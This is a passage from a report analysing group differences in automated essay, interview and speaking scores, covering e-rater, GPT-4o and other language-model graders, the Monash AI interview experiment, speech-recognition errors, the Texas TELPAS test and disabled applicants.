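A possible explanation is that some test-takers had memorized well-organized paragraphs that they could use with any question. A human rater easily notices that such an essay is off-topic, but e-rater gives higher scores to long, well-formed paragraphs with few errors, as memorized ones are. If coaching schools teach the technique in one place but not in another, countries with the same language can get different results.

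E-rater also differed from human raters in the other direction, giving African American test-takers lower scores on the GRE than the raters did. Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, asked whether such differences came from faults in e-rater, in the human scoring or in both. They concluded that the two worked differently, with raters seeming to follow conditional rules and e-rater adding up weighted features.

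Suppose a rater never gives more than a 2 to an essay that ignores the question. A weighted sum of essay features has no such limit, so good grammar and a long, tidy structure can raise the same essay to a 4. The two methods can agree on most essays and still score a group differently if its essays ignore the question more often.

These differences had little effect on the scores people received because the GRE used e-rater only to check the human rater's score, a safeguard that is missing when an engine scores essays alone. If a rater gave a 3 and e-rater gave a 4, the 3 stood unless the two scores were too far apart, whereas averaging them would have produced a 3.5.

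### GPT-4o and Asian American pupils

Johnson and Zhang (2024), in *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, tested the large language model GPT-4o without giving it any rated essays as examples. According to the Hechinger Report, which saw a draft of the ETS research, the test used 13,121 argumentative essays that American pupils in grades 8 to 12 wrote between 2015 and 2019. Expert raters had scored the essays from 1 to 6, and GPT-4o used the same rubric. Neither the raters nor the model had information about the pupils' ethnicity.

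GPT-4o gave lower scores than the human raters to every group, averaging 2.8 against their 3.7. Its scores were about 0.9 points lower for White, Black and Hispanic pupils, and about 1.1 points lower for Asian American pupils, whose average fell from 4.3 to 3.2 but was still the highest of any group. Johnson and Zhang considered the larger drop for Asian American pupils unfair and big enough to matter, but could not explain it.

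Part of the explanation may be that GPT-4o hardly used the top of the scale. The raters gave 732 essays a 6, and GPT-4o gave only three essays a 6. On average, the raters scored Asian American pupils 0.6 points higher than pupils as a whole, while GPT-4o scored them only 0.4 points higher. If GPT-4o's scores rise by two-thirds of a point for every point the raters' scores rise, any group that averages 4.3 from the raters will average 1.1 points less from GPT-4o, whatever its ethnicity.

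By the same rule, groups that score below average should lose fewer points. A reader who commented on the article calculated that GPT-4o's average score was 73% of the raters' average for Black and Hispanic pupils and 77% for white pupils. If each group lost about 0.9 points, the raters' averages were about 3.3 and 3.9. The rule predicts losses of about 0.8 and 1.0, so Black and Hispanic pupils did slightly worse than expected, and white pupils slightly better. This is only weak evidence, because the figures are heavily rounded. A better test would compare pupils from different groups who received the same score from the raters.

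The penalty for Asian American pupils seems to depend on how the model is prompted. In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score about 5,200 essays from another American collection. They gave it a sample essay for each score and told it what share of essays received each score. Its average score was close to the human raters' for every group, and the difference for Asian and Pacific Islander pupils was not statistically significant.

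However, Burleigh and colleagues counted a difference as practically significant only if it reached half a standard deviation, whereas Texas allows its engine a difference of only 0.15. An extra loss of 0.2 points, like the one ETS found, would probably fall well below Burleigh's threshold. GPT-4o also still gave no 6s, so the strongest writers in each group were scored too low even where the group's average was right.

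### Why the direction changed

E-rater favored some Asian test-takers, while GPT-4o marked Asian American pupils down. The simplest explanation is that the two groups have little in common beyond a broad label. The first were adults in China applying to American graduate schools, some of whom had memorized paragraphs, and the second were pupils in American schools.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because another automated scorer has favored Asian American pupils. The Hechinger Report describes a system from a 2021 coding competition, built on the language model BERT, that scored their answers to a reading test higher than human raters did. Its developers had trained it on raters' scores, as ETS had trained e-rater, whereas GPT-4o had no such training.

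Training on raters' scores could affect which groups a machine favors by changing how it scores long essays. The 18 untrained language models described earlier typically scored the longest essays lower than raters did, while trained engines usually give longer essays higher scores. If Asian American pupils, the strongest writers in the ETS collection, also wrote the longest essays, a trained engine would tend to favor them and an untrained model would mark them down. Comparing essays of the same length and the same rating would test this. Until someone does, the safest conclusion is that whether a machine scores a group higher or lower than raters do depends on which features it gives more weight to than raters do, and on which group's essays have them.

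### First languages on the TOEFL

Gayed's test of a model trained on 480 rated essays covers far more languages than the work on e-rater. The model, based on Google's Gemma 3, put 78% of the 12,100 TOEFL essays in the same band (low, medium or high) as ETS's raters. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far each group's essays scored above or below the average for their band, alongside two possible explanations.

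| First language | Score compared with others in the band | Essays in the training set | Essays that raters put in the high band |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 26 | 61% |
| French | +0.32 | 23 | 42% |
| Hindi | +0.29 | 13 | 58% |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 52 | 42% |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 9 | 36% |
| Italian | −0.01 | 5 | 28% |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 7 | 32% |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 83 | 25% |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 30 | 18% |
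| Japanese | −0.34 | 50 | 17% |
| Korean | −0.34 | 56 | 23% |

The number of training essays doesn't explain the pattern. Spanish and Korean speakers had almost the same number and opposite results, and Chinese speakers had the most but scored below average. The last column follows the scores closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. As described earlier, the width of the bands could produce this pattern even if the scorer were fair. So could a model that gives too much credit to features shared by German and Hindi speakers' English.

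A rough calculation can separate the two a little. Assume that each region's ratings follow a bell curve, and that the raters' averaged scores have a reliability of 0.8. A scorer that measured writing ability perfectly would then place essays by speakers of the four European languages above those by Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers by the amounts in the middle column:

| Band | Gap expected from a perfect scorer | Gap Gayed found |
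|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Medium | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| High | 0.25 | 0.30 |

On these assumptions, wide bands and noisy ratings account for about half of the gap in the lower bands and most of it in the high band. The remaining gap, about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, may be bias.

The model moved 91 of the 188 high essays by Japanese speakers down to medium and raised 84 of their 233 low essays. These changes nearly cancel, so the average band for Japanese speakers changed by at most 0.06, whether the model moved the misplaced medium essays up or down. An audit that compared only averages would have missed that the model lowered almost half of the high essays by Japanese speakers, compared with 14% of those by German speakers.

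A different model has also favored German speakers. Gayed cites a 2025 test by Liu, Qi and Lu, who trained GPT-3.5 on essays from the same collection and tested it on essays by speakers of four languages. The model scored all four groups higher than the raters did, with the largest gap, 0.29 standard deviations, for German speakers. The test compared whole-group averages, so the position of essays within a band cannot explain that gap.

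Gayed's model and e-rater gave opposite results for Chinese and Korean speakers on the same test. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because ETS compared e-rater directly with human raters, while Gayed compared essays within bands.

### English learners in primary school

Automated scoring affects pupils learning English in American schools differently from adults taking the TOEFL. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) used 541 essays about national parks or crabs by pupils in grades 3 and 4. Roughly a third of the third graders and nearly half of the fourth graders were English learners. The older engine it tested was a modern version of Ellis Page's PEG, which now measures more than 800 features and uses neural networks. The language models received the rubric, five scored essays and an instruction to reason step by step.

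The table gives each scorer's agreement with a rater (QWK) on the total score:

| Scorer | Other pupils | English learners |
|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.54 |

All four systems agreed less with the rater on English learners' essays, and PEG's agreement fell the most. PEG's errors were 0.69 points larger for English learners than for other pupils, on a total score from 6 to 30. The language models' errors were slightly smaller for English learners, though this difference could be due to chance.

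Agreement can be lower without larger errors because kappa also falls when scores are less spread out, and English learners' scores may lie closer together. The language models may therefore have scored the two groups more evenly than the table suggests. Among pupils with the same human score, being an English learner explained a small but statistically significant share of the variation in the language models' errors, about 1% to 1.6%.

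Huang and Wilson measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so the results cannot show whether any machine scored English learners too low. Only 57 essays had a second rater. On the ideas score, the two raters also disagreed more on English learners' essays, by about a quarter of a point, so some of the difference in machine errors may arise because those essays are hard for anyone to score consistently.

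### How many English learners the training set needs

An engine might be worse at scoring English learners partly because it has seen few of their answers. In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training answers that came from English learners. They used short answers to 21 questions from California's eighth-grade science test, each scored 0, 1 or 2. For each question, they trained BERT separately on four sets of answers of the same size, drawn from the natural mix of pupils (about 15% English learners), an equal mix of English learners and other pupils, English learners alone, and other pupils alone.

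With about 30,000 or 1,000 answers in each set, the mix made little difference. The ten questions with only about 200 English learners' answers gave these typical results, where the gap is how many points other pupils scored above English learners:

| Source of the scores | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | – | 0.49 |
| Model trained on the natural mix | 76% | 0.47 |
| Model trained on an equal mix | 76% | 0.37 |
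| Model trained on English learners only | 54% | 0.14 |
| Model trained on other pupils only | 74% | 0.43 |

Adding English learners to the training data narrowed the gap, but the model with the smallest gap was wrong almost half the time. On at least one question its gap was exactly zero, as it would be if the model gave every pupil the same score. Guo and colleagues count any departure from the raters' gap as a distortion, and by that standard the natural mix did best.

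Their finding that 1,000 answers are enough is less certain than it sounds, because that part of the test had only five questions. With five, the statistical test they used cannot reach the usual 5% threshold, even if a model widens the gap on every question. The similar size of the gaps, 0.33 of a point in the raters' scores and 0.28 to 0.34 in the models' scores, is better support for the finding.

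The answers were also to science questions and were only a few words or a sentence long. A pupil's English affects every line of an essay and usually counts towards the score, so the result may not hold for essays.

### When the model recognizes a non-native writer

In the test by Yang and colleagues described earlier, GPT-4o's typical error was 0.21 of a point larger for non-native than for native speakers when it had guessed the writer's background correctly. Among the other writers, its typical error was 0.04 of a point smaller for non-native speakers.

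In a regression, Yang and colleagues found that the model's error rose by half a point for non-native writers it had recognized as such. Several baseline errors in the same regression are negative, so "error" must have a direction and can't just mean the size of a mistake. Yang and colleagues do not say whether a positive error means a score that is too high or too low. These figures therefore don't show that the model marked non-native writers down, and it may have scored the recognized writers more generously.

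An earlier test of GPT-4 on short essays by people learning English reportedly found no significant difference by gender or first language.

### Changing only the style, the dialect or the writer

None of these comparisons can separate the effect of the writer's group from the quality of the essay, but an experiment can, by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer with grammatical errors, in slang, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, graded every version from 1 to 10. The researchers instructed the models in the prompt not to penalize grammar, style, informal language or non-standard English.

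On the 20 essay questions, both models penalized every kind of rewriting:

| Change to the essay | Points lost with Llama 3.3 | Points lost with Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Slang | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The penalties were also consistent across essays. Llama's penalty for slang had a standard deviation of only about 0.45, so nearly every essay lost between one and three points. In mathematics and programming, the same changes lowered scores by at most 0.4 of a point, and usually by almost nothing. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that the models can check whether an answer such as x = 4 is correct, but that their judgment of an argument may be influenced by associations between informal writing and poor work.

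The essays were few, and the researchers wrote all of them. Turning a formal argument into slang can also make it vaguer, so part of the penalty may be deserved. That explanation is less convincing for non-native phrasing, which changes mainly articles and prepositions. Both models' scores also correlated only weakly with human scores, at 0.32 and 0.34, so the models were poor graders in general. Some penalty for grammatical errors would be correct on a writing test that awards points for conventions, but these models applied one after being instructed not to.

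A grader can also mistake the grammar of African American English, which has its own consistent rules, for errors. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), language models rated the traits of people who had written tweets. They rated writers of African American English less favorably than writers of standard English, both when they saw one tweet at a time and when they compared two. Naming the dialect usually made the difference larger. The study did not test the grading of school essays, but the result is a warning for scoring systems that choose the better of two texts.

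Some experiments keep the writing the same and change only the description of the writer. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review, describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing samples. The prompts varied the eighth-grade author's race, family income or type of school, and the scores changed with the description. Burleigh and colleagues cite a study in which pupils described as Black or white got higher scores than those described as Hispanic or given no race, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of prejudice against every minority.

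ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, and current models may not behave the same way. A school can avoid this kind of bias in any case by removing names and descriptions before scoring, but style and dialect will remain unless the essay is rewritten. Style may reveal little about some groups, however. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) found in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* that language models struggle to identify a writer's race from an essay.

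### If the raters are the biased ones

Most of these findings treat the human score as correct, so a fair machine will seem to overrate any group that the raters marked too low. The figures for e-rater and mainland China would look the same if raters had unfairly suspected good essays of being memorized. Group averages alone are not enough to determine whether the machine or the raters were wrong, so Ramineni and Williamson also had people review the essays.

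Comparing automated scores with human ones can also miss a bias that both share. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wilson and Huang in which an automated system had no bias of its own against English learners but reproduced one in the human scores, so a comparison with those raters would not have revealed the bias. In Burleigh and colleagues' test, GPT-4o scored Black pupils 0.71 standard deviations below Asian and Pacific Islander pupils, and the raters' scores had a gap in the same direction. The raters had received training against bias, but a prejudice that they and the model share could still account for part of the gap.

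The objection is weakest against experiments like Jadhav and colleagues', which compare two versions of the same essay and so need no human score. It is also weak for the ETS test of GPT-4o, because the raters did not know which pupils were Asian American and could have favored them only through something in the text. The objection is strong for English learners, because their grammar is visible in every essay, and a rater who is supposed to be scoring ideas may be unable to ignore it.

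Pupils' later results can help show whether essay scores are biased. Guo and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Reed and Mercer that used scores from teachers and expert raters to predict pupils' results on a later writing test, and found no evidence of bias against English learners. That is reassuring about those raters, but the study would also have found no bias if the later test had been scored with the same prejudice.

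### Findings that repeat and findings that don't

The most consistent finding is that models bunch scores towards the middle. GPT-4o gave almost no 6s in the ETS test and none in Burleigh and colleagues' test, and Gayed's model moved 27% of high-scoring essays down a band. This lowers the scores of strong writers in every group, so it does more harm to groups with many strong writers. Differences between boys and girls were small in each study that reported them. Burleigh and colleagues found a gap of 0.08 standard deviations in GPT-4o's scores, and Yang and colleagues found errors about 0.06 of a point larger for girls. Two models trained on different essays overrated German speakers, and two untrained models penalized informal and non-native phrasing.

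The direction of the difference for Asian writers varied with the population, the engine and possibly the prompt. PEG made larger errors for English learners than for other pupils, but three language models did not, and the Texas engine's scores were almost as close to the raters' for English learners as for everyone else. Even the largest of these studies can therefore only suggest what to check, and a school that wants to know how its own scorer performs for a group has to test that scorer with the prompt and kind of essay it will use.

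## Group differences in interview and presentation scores

The most detailed evidence on group differences in interview scores comes from the Monash University experiment, in which a commercial tool and professional recruiters scored the same applicants for real jobs. Avery and colleagues also looked up what those applicants were doing a year later, so they could compare both sets of scores with an outcome that neither the tool nor the recruiters decided.

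### The Monash field experiment

In April 2024 the researchers began advertising three jobs on American job boards on behalf of an organization: programmer, web designer and content creator. They received 3,296 applications in about two months and assigned the applicants to groups at random. A control group of 667 only had to click a link to confirm that they were still interested. The researchers invited another 94 to a live interview on Zoom, and the other 2,535 to record answers to five set questions, by video or audio, of up to two minutes each.

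The main comparison covers 1,019 people who recorded an interview. The tool scored only a transcript of each answer, on a scale from 0 to 5. Four experienced recruiters from an international firm watched or listened to the recordings and applied the same rubric. They did not know they were in an experiment or that a machine was scoring the same people. On 100 interviews that all four scored, the recruiters' scores correlated with one another at 0.66. The tool's scores correlated with the recruiters' at 0.43.

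The table shows the score gaps in each set of scores. Underrepresented minorities here are nearly all Black or Hispanic applicants.

| Score gap, in standard deviations | Tool | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +0.25 | −0.11 |
| Underrepresented minorities compared with white and Asian applicants | +0.19 | −0.14 |

The recruiters' gap between women and men is small enough to be due to chance, but the other three gaps are statistically significant. In both rows, the tool's gap and the recruiters' gap go in opposite directions.

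The tool's shortlist had a larger share of women and underrepresented minorities than the recruiters'. Men made up 63% of the recruiters' top quarter and 48% of the tool's. Underrepresented minorities made up 30% of the recruiters' top quarter and 37% of the tool's. The differences look larger in the top tenth, but the recruiters' top tenth contains the same people as their top quarter because so many applicants tied on the recruiters' highest scores.

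Men were 59% of those who recorded an interview. Based on that share, the tool shortlisted men at about 0.65 times the rate of women, while the recruiters shortlisted women at about 0.84 times the rate of men. Under the four-fifths rule, the tool's ratio would count as evidence of adverse impact on men, and the recruiters' ratio would pass.

Avery and colleagues did not test why the two sets of scores differ by group. One possible reason is that the recruiters could see or hear each applicant, while a transcript leaves out the face and most of the accent. The tool's maker may also have penalized the model for score gaps between groups during training, as HireVue does. Giving the recruiters transcripts instead of recordings would help separate these explanations.

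### Which scores predicted a new job

Neither gap alone shows who was right. About a year after the applications, the researchers found LinkedIn profiles for roughly 80% of the applicants and recorded whether each person's employer or job title had changed. The table shows how much more likely each outcome was for applicants who scored one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome | Tool's score | Recruiters' score |
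|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 points | +3.9 points |
| Unemployed applicant found work | +7.9 points | +1.2 points |
| Senior job title | +6.1 points | −1.2 points |

Avery and colleagues describe the tool's scores as generally at least twice as predictive as the recruiters' scores. For predicting whether applicants got a new job, the outcome with the most data, the ratio is 1.8, and the difference falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. But when they put both scores into one formula, the tool's score kept almost all of its predictive value and the recruiters' score added almost nothing. The result for seniority is statistically the clearest but means less, because many applicants with senior titles probably already had them, or the experience for them, when they applied.

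Neither the tool's scores nor the recruiters' scores predicted very well who got a new job. The tool's scores explained 2% of the variation and the recruiters' scores explained 0.6%, which correspond to correlations of about 0.14 and 0.08.

Most interviews had only one recruiter, but more recruiters would not have predicted much better who got a new job. By the formula for averaging raters given earlier, four recruiters per interview would have had a reliability of about 0.89 instead of 0.66, which would have raised their correlation with getting a new job only to about 0.09.

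The researchers found other weaknesses in the recruiters' scoring. Recruiters' scores for later questions correlated with their scores for the first at more than 0.80, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the tool, so the first answer may have influenced how they scored the rest. Their scores also rose over the working day, and nearly half of the scores fell between 3 and 4. These habits would make the scores noisier, but they don't explain why the recruiters scored women and minorities lower than the tool did.

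Using a new job as the outcome also has a weakness, because an applicant usually has to pass another employer's interview to get one. A tool that measured interview skill would predict who gets a new job well, even if it measured nothing about how well people work.

The results also allow a rough check of Cleary's rule that people with equal scores should do equally well later. At the tool's average score, the published formulas give women a 40% chance of a new job and men 46%, and minorities 42% and other applicants 45%. Differences of this size could be due to chance in a sample of about 800. If they are real, either the tool slightly overrates women and minorities, or other employers' recruiters underrate them, as the recruiters in this study may have done.

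The experiment covers three technology jobs in one country and four recruiters. A chart of the recruiters' scores by time of day labels the hours "IST", which usually means Indian time, so the recruiters may have been abroad when they judged the American speakers. Minorities made up 31% of the applicants whose profiles the researchers found and 38% of the rest. The main comparison also leaves out 25 people whose answers were too short for the tool to score, and Avery and colleagues do not say which groups those people came from.

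The paper does not name the tool's maker, but its description of the tool closely matches HireVue's description of its own models. The researchers also thank Josh Liff, first author of the HireVue study of job performance described earlier, for feedback. The Australian Research Council funded the research. None of this undermines the random assignment, but it would be useful to repeat the study with another vendor's tool, especially one that uses a large language model.

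### The applicants who never record an interview

Only people who finish an interview get a score. Of those invited to record an interview, 40% did, compared with 68% of those invited to a live interview and 85% of a control group who only had to click to confirm their interest. Asking for a recorded interview therefore cut the share who continued by 53% relative to the control group. The live interview is the more useful comparison for an employer, but that group had only 94 people, so its figure could be off by about nine points either way.

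Men and women were equally likely to continue in the control group, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to finish a recorded interview. Minority applicants did not drop out more often than others. Strong applicants dropped out at least as often as everyone else. Among the top quarter by résumé score, 89% continued in the control group and 40% recorded an interview. Telling applicants that AI would assess them lowered completion by about three percentage points, which could be due to chance, and asking for video instead of audio lowered it by six.

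To find out why people dropped out, Avery and colleagues showed a hypothetical invitation to 606 people with suitable skills. Those invited to a recorded interview guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for a live one. They also rated the process less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8. People who thought that more applicants had been invited, or that the process was less fair, said they were less likely to finish.

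So some women drop out because of the recorded format before the tool's scores can favor them. Men's share of the pool was about five points higher after recorded interviews than in the control group, but this gap is smaller than the 15-point difference between the two shortlists. An employer that already uses recorded interviews would probably shortlist more women with this tool than with these recruiters. The live group was too small to split by gender, so the experiment doesn't show whether the employer would shortlist more women this way than after live interviews.

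### Adding the voice and the face

The Monash tool used only words. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, tested the effect of adding voice and video. For this experiment, which is separate from the one with 511 students described earlier, they collected mock interviews from 733 people, mostly undergraduates. Trained research assistants rated each person's hirability. The researchers then matched men and women so that both groups had the same average rating, which left 262 of each.

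They trained models on the words, on the voice, on face and body movements, and on all three together. The selection-rate ratio assumes that an employer takes the top 10%. The last column shows how well a program could tell men from women using the same measurements, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Measurements | Rank correlation with raters | Correlation for women minus men | Selection-rate ratio | Telling men from women |
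|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Face and movement | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

Adding voice and visual data to the words improved accuracy by 0.01. It also let the model identify each person's gender with near certainty, doubled the difference in accuracy between women and men, and lowered the selection-rate ratio to below 0.80.

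Some of these ratios are weaker evidence of bias than they look. Booth and colleagues always divide the smaller selection rate by the larger, so chance alone pulls the ratio below 1. A program that picked 52 of the 524 people at random would have an average ratio of about 0.82. Compared with that, 0.87 is no sign of a problem, 0.76 is a slight sign, and 0.52 for the face is clearly bad. Booth and colleagues do not report which sex the models selected less often.

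The differences in accuracy are uncertain too. With all three kinds of measurement, the women's correlation was higher in each of the 100 times the researchers repeated the training, but every repetition used the same 524 people. In new samples of that size, the difference would typically vary by about 0.07, so a difference of 0.09 could easily be due to chance. The better argument for leaving out voice and face is that they add little accuracy, which agrees with what HireVue reported when it dropped facial analysis.

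When a model's scores differ by gender in these studies, they tend to favor women. In *Beyond traditional interviews* (2024), models trained on the words, faces and voices of 710 people in mock interviews often widened gender differences in women's favor. Women also gained in the experiment with 511 students and from the Monash tool. The Monash tool did not use voices or faces, so those cannot be the whole cause.

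### Confident and hedged answers

A model that scores only words can still respond to how people phrase things. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) paired a confident answer ("My greatest strength is problem-solving") with a hedged one ("I think one of my strengths is problem-solving") for each of 100 interview questions, mostly for software engineers. Seven open language models scored the answers from 1 to 5, each assessing 20 simulated ten-question interviews in each style.

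Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, about 20% lower. Every model scored the confident version higher, by between 0.41 points and 1.30 points (Llama 3.3 70B).

Part of the penalty may be deserved, because some pairs differ in content as well as tone. When asked how they balance several projects, the confident applicant mentions task management tools, while the hedged one says they try to prioritize by urgency and impact. The models also had to judge "depth", and a concrete answer has more of it.

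Kharchenko and colleagues present hedging as a proxy for gender, but the link is weak in the figures they cite. In one study of job interviews, women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men 20.3, which is 4.6 and 4.3 hedges in a 210-word answer. A penalty on hedging would therefore barely change the average gap between women and men. It would affect anyone who hedges constantly, perhaps out of politeness, much more.

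Kharchenko and colleagues also removed words such as "the" and "a" from answers, as speakers of Korean and many Slavic languages often do in English. Four of the seven models scored these answers significantly differently from the originals. They published the significance levels but not the size of the differences, so the test shows only that some models are sensitive to non-native grammar. All seven models were small or are now old, and commercial interview tools may behave differently.

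### When speech recognition mishears some groups more

A program that scores transcripts depends on the speech recognition software that produces them. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that major speech recognition systems still make far more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. In a 2020 test of five commercial systems, the average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when both groups spoke identical phrases, so it came mainly from how the words sounded.

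Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, tested whether speech recognition errors change interview scores. They used two sets of mock interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people, and compared one human transcript of each interview with four automatic ones. The commercial services were less accurate for one group than the other in nearly every comparison of non-native with native English speakers, people of color with white people, and women with men. The researchers then trained and tested scoring models on the different transcripts. The errors did not lead to meaningful measurement bias, either in the groups' average scores or in how well the scores matched the raters'.

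Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, found the opposite in a study of software that gives mathematics tutors feedback on how they talk to pupils. The software transcribes a session with OpenAI's Whisper and labels each thing the tutor says, for instance as a request for a pupil to explain their reasoning. The researchers analyzed 88 sessions by 34 Black and white tutors. Both the transcripts and the labels were less accurate for the Black tutors. The Black tutors' talk was of higher quality when measured from human transcripts, but this advantage did not appear when it was measured from the automatic ones.

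Both results can be true because single words matter more when software labels a tutor's remark than when it scores an interview. The tutors' 18,379 remarks lasted 3.4 seconds on average, so most contained only a few words, and one mistake can change a remark's label. An interview lasts several minutes, and an applicant who worked in a team will mention it more than once.

Suppose a program mistranscribes any given word 35% of the time for one speaker and 19% of the time for another. If each speaker uses a word that affects the score once, it will be missing from 35% of the first speaker's transcripts and 19% of the second's. If each uses it five times, the program will miss all five in only 0.5% and 0.02% of cases. Repetition can therefore reduce the effect of these errors on one of the Monash tool's methods, which records only whether a word appears in an answer.

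This protection would fail in several situations:

- **Short answers.** With a sentence or two, there is little repetition to make up for a lost word.
- **The same mistake every time.** If an accent makes a program mishear the name of a programming language, it will probably mishear it in every sentence.
- **Scores for fluency, vocabulary or grammar.** The program's mistakes then look like the speaker's own.
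- **A transcript that breaks down.** If a strong accent leaves an interview without a score, an average taken over scored interviews does not include that person.

Hickman and colleagues' result is reassuring for ordinary recorded interviews. It does not cover AI interviewers that adapt to a candidate's answers, because a misheard answer can also change the next question.

### The Texas speaking test

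English learners in Texas take a test called TELPAS, which is meant to measure speech itself. About a million pupils take it each spring. Until 2018, a teacher rated each pupil's speaking from a conversation or from observation during the year. Since then, pupils have answered prompts through a microphone, and software has scored most of the recordings. The Texas Tribune's *After six years of low scores for students learning English*, an analysis from 2024, found that about half of pupils in grades 4 to 12 got the top speaking score in the four years before the change, compared with about 10% each year since.

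Low scores can keep pupils in remedial English lessons and out of advanced courses. Edith Treviño, a consultant who helps pupils prepare, told the newspaper she worries that the software penalizes fluent children who have an accent, mix in words from their first language or avoid academic language. The Texas Education Agency replied that such adjustments are not unusual when a state starts assessing everyone in a standardized way.

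The scoring software and the new format were introduced together, so the drop alone cannot show which caused it, but rescoring gives a rough limit on the software's share. Human reviewers raised 13% of the speaking scores that districts asked them to check in 2022, and 9% in 2023. If 13% of all pupils' scores were too low, and every correction lifted a pupil to the top level, the share at the top would rise from 10% to at most 23%, still less than half of what it was before the drop. Most of the drop must have another cause, such as talking to a machine, the expected answer length of 45 to 90 seconds, or teachers who had been generous to pupils they knew.

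The software still seems to make more mistakes than people do. It had given more than 95% of the scores that reviewers raised, although people scored or checked roughly a fifth of the answers. On the state's essays, by contrast, the engine's share of the raised scores was smaller than its estimated share of all scores. Careful selection probably doesn't explain the difference, because districts could not hear the recordings when they chose what to submit. However, reviewers may be more likely to agree with a score given by a person.

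Neither the state's reply nor the newspaper's analysis compares scores by accent or first language. Making that comparison among pupils with equally good English would show whether Treviño is right.

### Applicants with disabilities

Scoring only the transcript removes the most obvious risks for some disabled applicants, because the model cannot mark down a blind person for not looking at the camera, an autistic person for looking away to think, or a stroke survivor for limited facial movement. Systems that score eye contact or expression, as many presentation coaching tools do, still carry these risks.

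A program trained mostly on hearing speakers may have trouble recognizing a deaf person's pronunciation, and it can transcribe the repeated sounds and pauses of a stutter as extra or missing words. Time limits also put slower speakers at a disadvantage. In two minutes, a person speaking at 140 words a minute says 280 words, while someone with a speech impairment who speaks half as fast says 140 and has less room for the examples that raise a score. An applicant who uses sign language has no speech to transcribe, and if an interpreter speaks for them, the model scores the interpreter's choice of words.

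In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its partners filed a complaint against HireVue and Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal job discrimination agency. They filed it on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit and had applied for a promotion. According to the complaint, she asked for captions typed by a person for her HireVue interview, and Intuit refused. She did not get the promotion, and the feedback advised her to practice "active listening". The ACLU argued that automatic speech recognition works worse for deaf speakers and for people who speak non-standard dialects.

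Both companies denied the claims. HireVue said the complaint was based on a misunderstanding of the technology, because Intuit had not used HireVue's AI scoring in that interview. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. If HireVue is right, the case is not evidence about automated scores, but it still raises the question of access, because an applicant who can't follow the question will give a poor answer whether a person or a machine scores it.

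Statistics like those used for women and minorities are little help in assessing fairness to disabled applicants. An employer that interviews a thousand people may have only a handful of deaf applicants, whose speech varies widely, so their selection-rate ratio would be almost pure chance. Testing individual applicants works better. The employer can have a person transcribe a disabled applicant's answers, score both that transcript and the automatic one with the model, and compare the results. Any difference comes from the speech recognition. This test would not detect a penalty for short answers or unusual phrasing, which appear in both transcripts.

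### Ratings of TED talks

There is little research so far on group bias in presentation scores. *Detection and Mitigation of Bias in Ted Talk Ratings* (Acharyya, Das and colleagues, 2020) studied the labels that viewers gave to talks on the TED website, such as "inspiring", "informative" or "long-winded". It found that the ratings differed with the speaker's race and gender, and interpreted this as implicit bias among viewers. A model trained to predict those ratings could learn the same pattern.

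But the ratings could also differ because speakers from different groups chose different subjects. A talk about surviving a war is likely to be rated "inspiring" whoever gives it. The viewers were volunteers with no rubric, so they were more like the raters of the ChaLearn videos than teachers marking a student's talk.

Researchers have since done little testing of presentation scores by group, and the collections that developers use are too small for much of it. The Madrid collection has only six women among its 46 individual speakers, so a score gap between men and women would have to reach about 0.9 standard deviations, several times the gaps in the Monash experiment, before researchers could tell it from chance. Researchers could test more cheaply by having actors from different groups, or one speaker using different accents, deliver the same script and then comparing the scores.

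## Changing a model to narrow a gap

A developer who finds that a scoring model gives one group lower scores than another can change the ratings, the training examples, the features, the training objective or the finished scores. Each remedy is based on an assumption about why the gap exists, and several make the scores less accurate.

### Better raters

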